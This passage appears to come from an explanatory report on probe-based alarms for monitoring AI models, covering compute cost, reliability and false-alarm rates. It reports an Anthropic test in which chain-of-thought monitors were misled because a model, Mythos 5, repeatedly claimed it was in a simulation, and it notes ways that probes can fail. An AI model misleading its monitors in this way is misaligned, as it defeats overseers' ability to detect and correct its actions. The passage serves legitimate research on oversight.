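Alarms are already in use, partly because they can require very little computation. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B needs about 3,600 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs roughly 9 billion. An alarm doesn't have to explain anything, but it has to go off at the right times, and whether alarms do so reliably is still uncertain. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. In an Anthropic test, one set of monitors that read chains of thought missed what Mythos 5 had done because they accepted its repeated claims that it was in a simulation. A probe can't be persuaded in that way, though it may fail on activations unlike those in its training data.

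False alarms are also a serious burden when problems are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity. An alarm that went off wrongly on one transcript in a thousand would have flagged about 481,000 harmless ones. A person or another model would then have to work out why each alarm went off, and a reliable trace of just that moment would help greatly.
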